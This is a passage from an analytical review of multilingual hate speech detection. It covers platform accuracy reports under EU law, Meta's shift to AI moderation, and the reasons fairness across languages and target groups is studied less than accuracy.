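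These figures should be read with caution. To know its recall, a platform has to know how many violations it missed, which means having people label a random sample of the posts it did not flag. YouTube's recall was 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, so the company may have calculated the two in different ways. X reported that it caught nearly 99% of violations, which outsiders can't check. The audit found that most hateful tweets stayed up for months, but it covered an earlier period and only one kind of violation, so it doesn't refute X's figure. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% despite a recall of 52%, presumably because violations are rare.

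The staffing figures are also hard to use. Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in English, and counted some Spanish and Portuguese moderators who also work on posts from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to any language. X reported more moderators who know English than moderators in total.

The reports by Facebook and Instagram give some indication of whether Danish or Italian users get worse service than English-speaking ones. But they combine all kinds of violation, so a Danish detector could be good at finding nudity and poor at finding hate speech, and the reports would not show the difference. They also don't break errors down by the group that a post attacks. The law only concerns the EU's 24 official languages, which don't include Arabic, Hebrew or Turkish, so even a perfect report would not have settled the dispute about Palestinian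 posts.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules "over the next few years". Reports in June suggested a much faster change. According to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a summary of the original Financial Times report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, four people familiar with the plans said that large language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review in 2026, and that human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also limits the 90% figure to "specific content formats" and gives the end of the year as the target. Some headlines overstated the change, including Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, which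 applied the figure to staff.

The reports therefore support the claim that human review was cut sharply, but not that nine out of ten moderators were dismissed. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by APC, a network of civil society groups, notes that Meta also cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some in the teams that deal with hate speech and disinformation. It warns that the effects will be worst in countries where Meta's moderation was already thin and where online abuse has led to violence before.

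The evidence so far on languages other than English is anecdotal. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that they should leave up. Some of the remaining teams have half or two thirds of their former staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta rejects this, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

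Both accounts could be true. If English made up 80% of the mistakes and these fell by a fifth, mistakes in all other languages could rise by 15% and the total would still be 13% lower. The employees may also be describing the failures referred to them, which would be mostly serious ones even if the system had improved overall. Meta could answer the question by publishing its test results for each language. It already has to report accuracy by language for the EU's official languages, and its 2026 figures should show whether recall and precision in languages such as Danish and Dutch changed in line with English after the new systems took over.

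## Why fairness has been studied less than accuracy

The accuracy reports that platforms file under EU law don't show which groups the errors affect, and neither does most academic research on languages other than English. Literature reviews give some idea of the size of this gap, but the reasons for it are harder to establish because nearly all the evidence is indirect.

### How large the gap is

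In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) classified by hand the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. They wanted to know how many went beyond "square one", their term for the standard experiment of training a model on English data and trying to raise its accuracy or F1.

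| | All 461 papers | 58 papers on translation and multilinguality | 6 papers on ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested only on English | 69.4% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Measured only accuracy or F1 | 38.8% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Examined fairness or bias | 6.3% | 5.2% | 100% |

Only three of the 58 papers on translation and multilinguality examined fairness, and five of the six ethics papers tested only English. The 15.5% is low because translation has its own quality scores, not because those papers examined fairness. Fairness was almost as rare across the whole conference, so these figures don't show that multilingual researchers neglect it more than their colleagues do.

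At most four of the papers, fewer than 1%, combined any two of multilinguality, fairness and interpretability (explaining why a model gives a particular output). If researchers had chosen these topics independently, about 14 papers would have done so. Ruder and colleagues conclude that researchers usually depart from the standard experiment in one way at a time. For example, they may study Danish instead of English or measure fairness instead of F1, but they rarely do both.

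Those counts cover all of language technology. For hate speech, Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes the review as finding that 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported a fairness or bias analysis, and that studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. If the studies were split evenly between the two periods, about 7 of 28 earlier studies and 13 of 28 later ones would have reported one, a difference that chance could produce. The summary has no separate figure for English, so the share for other languages could be lower than 35.7%.

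Little of the research on bias outside English tests detectors. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024. Only eight measured how well a model classifies texts about or by different groups. Most of the others examined the associations inside a language model or the text it generates, and Gamboa and colleagues cite research suggesting that such associations are only weakly related to a model's behaviour in practical tasks. The topics were also narrow, with 92 of the 106 papers covering sexism and only eight including transgender people.

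In 2023, Ramesh and colleagues listed seven datasets for measuring fairness in languages other than English. All seven cover gender. Five include Spanish, three include Italian, and none includes Danish or Dutch.

### Competitions reward the best average

Many researchers work on hate speech through shared tasks, whose organisers usually rank teams by macro F1. *HSD Shared Task in VLSP Campaign 2019* (2020) describes a Vietnamese competition that used this metric, and *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes one in English, German and Hindi that did too. HaSpeeDe and HatEval also used it.

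Small differences decide these rankings. In one table in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021), the winner scored 0.7825 and the fourth-placed team 0.7775. If the winner had given up one point of macro F1 to treat groups more equally, it would have tied for fifth place. A loss of that size is realistic, since the remedy Nozza and colleagues tested on English misogyny detectors lowered AUC on real tweets by about one point.

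However, English competitions use the same measure. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) describes an English task on offensive language whose organisers ranked 115 teams by macro F1, in the same year that Davidson, Sap and their colleagues published their studies of racial bias. The ranking rule can help explain why fairness has been studied less than accuracy in every language, but not why it has been studied less in other languages than in English.

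It is also unclear how much a different ranking rule would change. When AMI 2020 added a fairness ranking, only half of its teams entered it. Jiang and Zubiaga list 24 competitions from 2018 to 2023, including both AMI tasks of 2018, but leave out the 2020 edition. By contrast, MultiPRIDE dealt with a fairness problem, reclaimed slurs, and attracted 19 teams, making it one of the most popular tasks at EVALITA 2026, but Ferrando and colleagues ranked the teams only by macro F1. Teams seem willing to work on fairness problems if somebody supplies the data, and they will optimise whatever score the organisers choose.

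### The dataset has to come first

Measuring a detector's errors requires labelled posts, and researchers working on languages other than English have spent much of their time producing them. English accounts for 26% of the language entries in Jiang and Zubiaga's survey of 82 datasets, followed by Hindi with 9% and German with 7%. Italian and Spanish are among the languages with roughly 2% to 5% each.

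Measuring errors by target group requires a dataset that records whom each post attacks. The survey counts 19 datasets that combine a yes-or-no label with a label for the target, but not all of them meet this requirement. For example, its table lists DKHATE and HatEval as having target labels, but neither dataset's labels name the group under attack.

Missing data only partly explains the shortage of fairness studies. These studies need datasets, but they do not always follow soon after a language's first ones. In English, Davidson and his co-authors released their tweet dataset in 2017 and published a bias study of it two years later. Italian had its first large collections in 2017 and 2018 and a fairness ranking in 2020. Dutch took longer, with the first version of DALC in 2021 and group-swapping tests in 2025. Danish has had DKHATE since 2020, but apparently nobody has yet published a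 fairness test of a Danish hate speech detector.

There is similar evidence from AI safety, a neighbouring field. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 21 resources for making language models safer in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent languages with little, moderate and plentiful data. Many gaps were only partly related to how much data a language had. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content, although Swahili has more resources in general. If a shortage of data were the only cause, Swahili should have had more of this material than Hausa, so the choice of topics must have mattered as well.

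### Tests need local knowledge

An English bias test seldom works after translation. In French, Spanish and Italian, replacing "women" with "men" also changes the form of the adjective. Gamboa and colleagues describe a French test that avoids this by using "Les femmes parlent à tort et à travers" (roughly, "Women talk all over the place") instead of "Les femmes sont bavardes" ("Women are talkative"). Finnish uses *hän* for both "he" and "she", so two English sentences that differ only in the pronoun have the same translation.

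Other difficulties are social rather than grammatical. Indian researchers had to add caste to their tests because English tests leave it out, and Chinese researchers added household registration, the official status that ties people to a place. Ramesh and colleagues argue that researchers need methods that don't require a new fairness dataset for each culture, because there are too many cultures to cover.

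The difficulty of adapting bias tests to other cultures explains why good tests are scarce, but it is a less convincing explanation for having no test at all, because many researchers skip that work. Of the 124 bias tests that Gamboa and colleagues examined, 14 showed no attention to cultural differences. Another 65 involved local annotators or experts but had no record of what had to be adapted.

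A useful first test can be small. AMI used nine Italian nouns, and Bauer and colleagues used a list of 85 Dutch terms. *Multilingual HateCheck* already provides test sentences in Italian, Spanish and Dutch, so any team working in those languages can report results by group without writing its own. Caselli and van der Veen ran the Dutch version but did not compare results across groups, so the work of building a test was not what stopped them.

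### Missing information about authors

Most datasets contain no reliable information about who wrote the posts, and European law makes some of this information hard to collect. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, or that concern a person's sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and, with safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, scientific research. A team that wants to know whether a detector wrongly flags more posts by Danish Muslims would have to get the users' consent or justify handling the data without it.

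Getting consent is practical for small groups. Ferrando and colleagues recorded the sexual orientation, gender, age and country of birth of their 165 annotators, who were paid volunteers. It is much harder to get consent from thousands of people whose tweets a researcher downloaded years ago, and those who agree may differ from those who don't answer.

Privacy rules may be one reason for the shortage of research on bias against authors, but they can't explain the shortage of research on target groups, because a researcher can test how a detector treats posts that mention Muslims or women without knowing anything about the author. The rules also don't prevent all research on authors. Age and gender are not among the regulation's specially protected categories, though its ordinary rules apply to them, and Hilte and colleagues recorded both for commenters in Flanders, Slovenia and Croatia.

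### Too few hateful posts for each group

Even a team with target labels may be unable to compare groups, because its test set contains too few hateful posts about each one. Suppose a detector finds a share $p$ of the $n$ hateful posts about a group. The approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the detector finds half of the posts, the margin depends on the number of posts as follows:

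| Hateful posts about the group | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31 |
| 31 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 400 | 5 |

Tonneau and colleagues found 31 hateful tweets among 20,000 from Kenya, for all groups combined. The formula is imprecise for ten posts, but a more exact method still gives a range of 24% to 76% for the true recall.

Comparing two groups is harder, since both figures are uncertain. If a detector finds 60% of 31 attacks on women and 40% of 31 attacks on Muslims, the margin of error for the difference is about 24 points, so the 20-point gap could be due to chance.

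Ordinary competition datasets can have too few examples per group to measure fairness reliably. The Hindi test set in *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* has 1,532 posts, of which 215 are labelled as hate speech. If these were split evenly among seven groups, each would have about 31 posts. In MultiPRIDE's Spanish test data, only ten of the reclaimed posts contain *bollera*, a slur for lesbians, so a system's recall on that word would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

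A researcher needs about 390 hateful posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between two groups, such as 55% against 45%. Seven groups would require about 2,730 posts. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, as in HateDay, and the groups are attacked equally often, finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 390,000 tweets. With three annotators per tweet, that is about 1.2 million judgements. Teams working on Danish or Dutch are unlikely to have the money for this.

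The calculation is a good reason for not comparing recall on random samples, but a much weaker one for not comparing false positives, because harmless posts are plentiful. With 400 harmless posts that mention a group and a false positive rate of 5%, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. Researchers can find these posts by keyword, although the results will then apply only to posts that use those words. Many of the clearest findings about bias concern false positives, including those on English detectors that flagged "gay" and on Italian tweets containing *porca puttana*.

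Hand-made test sentences avoid the shortage. Sentences made by filling 20 patterns with different words contain less statistical information than the same number of unrelated posts, but writing more patterns takes far less work than labeling 390,000 tweets.

### What students learn and reviewers expect

Ruder and colleagues also looked for causes in how researchers learn and publish. They asked teachers of introductory courses about the first experiment they had set their students and received 71 answers. More than three quarters had told students to optimise accuracy or F1. More than three quarters had used English data, even though most students in about two thirds of the classes shared a first language other than English. All five textbooks that the researchers checked also opened with an experiment that optimises performance, though the newest, from 2019, discusses fairness at some length.

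Peer review may add to the neglect of fairness. Conferences assign each paper to one area and recruit reviewers who know that area. A paper on fairness in Danish hate speech detection might go to an expert on fairness who doesn't see why Danish matters, or to an expert on multilingual models who wants higher scores. Commercial interests may also contribute, because companies earn most from languages with many users, and users may not ask how a system treats other people.

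These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The researchers counted only accepted papers, so they can't tell whether reviewers rejected work on fairness in smaller languages or nobody submitted it. The teachers who answered may also differ from those who didn't. It is also unclear whether broader papers are less likely to win awards. One of the eight award-winning papers at the 2021 conference covered more than one of the study's four topics, compared with 6.1% of all the papers, but eight papers are far too few for a reliable comparison.

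There is even less evidence about the role of funders. Public money paid for some of the relevant work, including the Dutch data that Bauer and colleagues reused and part of MultiPRIDE. These examples show that such work can get grants, but not that it gets them as easily as work on a new model.

Fairness may also have been studied less because few researchers work with the people who would ask about it. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024), a position paper based on 48 detection systems, argues that policymakers and non-profit organisations have taken little interest in this research, and partly blames the lack of ethical frameworks. An organisation that supports Roma families would probably want to know how many attacks on Roma a detector misses, but a team writing only for other researchers can publish without measuring this.

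### Should accuracy come first?

Some of the imbalance may be justified. Detectors did so badly on ordinary tweets in HateDay, with an average precision of 9.4%, that comparing their errors between groups can seem premature. Small gaps may mean only that a detector is guessing, as with BERT in Huang and colleagues' study. Improving a detector may also reduce bias without separate work on fairness. The two Danish name recognition models that met the fairness criteria were also the two most accurate, and recent large language models showed few of the false positive gaps that earlier English studies had found. On this view, a team with the money to label 2,000 posts should use it to detect more hate speech against all groups.

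Ruder and colleagues consider a related argument about scientific method. Researchers testing a new technique should change one thing at a time and keep the rest of the experiment familiar, which in practice means using English and measuring accuracy. Ruder and colleagues respond that a technique may work differently under other conditions. In one machine translation study they cite, methods for making a system faster had little effect on its performance but dramatically increased gender bias. A team that considers fairness only at the end of a project may find that an early decision caused the bias.

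The main objection is that an average can rise while detection gets worse for one group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 hateful posts, 900 about immigrants and 100 about transgender people, and a detector finds 60% of the posts about each group. An update raises recall to 70% for immigrants and lowers it to 40% for transgender people. Overall recall rises from 60% to 67%, and a paper that reports only this figure will present the update as an improvement. Accuracy can also stay level while fairness varies widely, as with Jigsaw's two AMI runs.

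Researchers and companies also choose detectors by their average scores. In their audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective API with the five most downloaded open-source detectors for each language, and used the one with the highest average precision for the rest of the analysis. That was reasonable for estimating how much hate speech moderators could find, but two detectors with nearly the same average precision may miss attacks on different groups, and a platform that compared them only by that score would not notice.

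Weak detectors are already in use. Meta hid comments from the Palestinian territories based on scores it knew were uncertain. The more mistakes a detector makes, the more it matters whom they harm, so low accuracy is in one respect a reason to study fairness sooner.

The argument for putting accuracy first is strongest against remedies that take a lot of work. If a better model is available, it makes little sense to spend a year equalising the errors of a Danish detector that misses half of all offensive comments. But the argument doesn't justify leaving out error rates by group when the test set is large enough and includes labels for the targets, because the team already has the predictions and can break them down in an afternoon.

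### Fairness research under other names

Counts of fairness studies depend on what researchers call their work. Gamboa and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "bias", "fair", "toxic", "harm" and "stereotyp". None of these appears in the title or abstract of the MultiPRIDE overview, which uses the term "slur reclamation", so the same search would miss that paper even if the search covered 2026. Ruder and colleagues count Nozza's study of *porca puttana* as research on fairness, although its title mentions only the limits of transfer between languages.

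Fairness research is also often labelled robustness. A robust detector gives the same output when an irrelevant part of the text changes. If that part is the name of a group, the test measures counterfactual fairness, and Garg and colleagues use both terms in the title of their paper. Functional tests such as HateCheck also belong here, because they include harmless sentences with identity terms. So does research on annotator disagreement, such as EXIST's.

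The gap is therefore somewhat smaller than the counts suggest. However, much of this work provides the data needed to measure fairness but doesn't measure it. EXIST records its annotators' gender and age but doesn't compare error rates between groups, and Ferrando and colleagues report how often each slur appears in the test data but not how often the systems misclassified it. The counts can also understate the gap, since most of the 106 papers on multilingual bias don't address how well a detector works for different groups.

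### Is the gap closing?

Whether other languages are catching up with English in research on the safety of large language models depends on whether one compares shares or numbers of papers. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted six papers from 2020 that dealt only with English and one that included other languages. For 2024, they counted 118 and 35. The share that included other languages rose from 14%, a figure based on a single paper, to 23%, but the gap between the two groups grew from five papers to 83.

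*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that English still dominates research on benchmarks, training methods and attacks. The review excluded English-only studies, so even papers that claim a wider scope concentrate on English.

These figures cover much more than hate speech. Within hate speech detection, the doubling in Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's review is the only measured trend, and it may partly reflect a habit of adding a short bias analysis to papers about something else. Another sign of change is that the practical guide by Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity treats fairness measures as a normal part of evaluating a multilingual detector, alongside accuracy scores and human judgement. If teams follow that advice, the next Danish or Spanish dataset will need labels that name the group under attack, which are much easier to add during the original labelling than afterwards.
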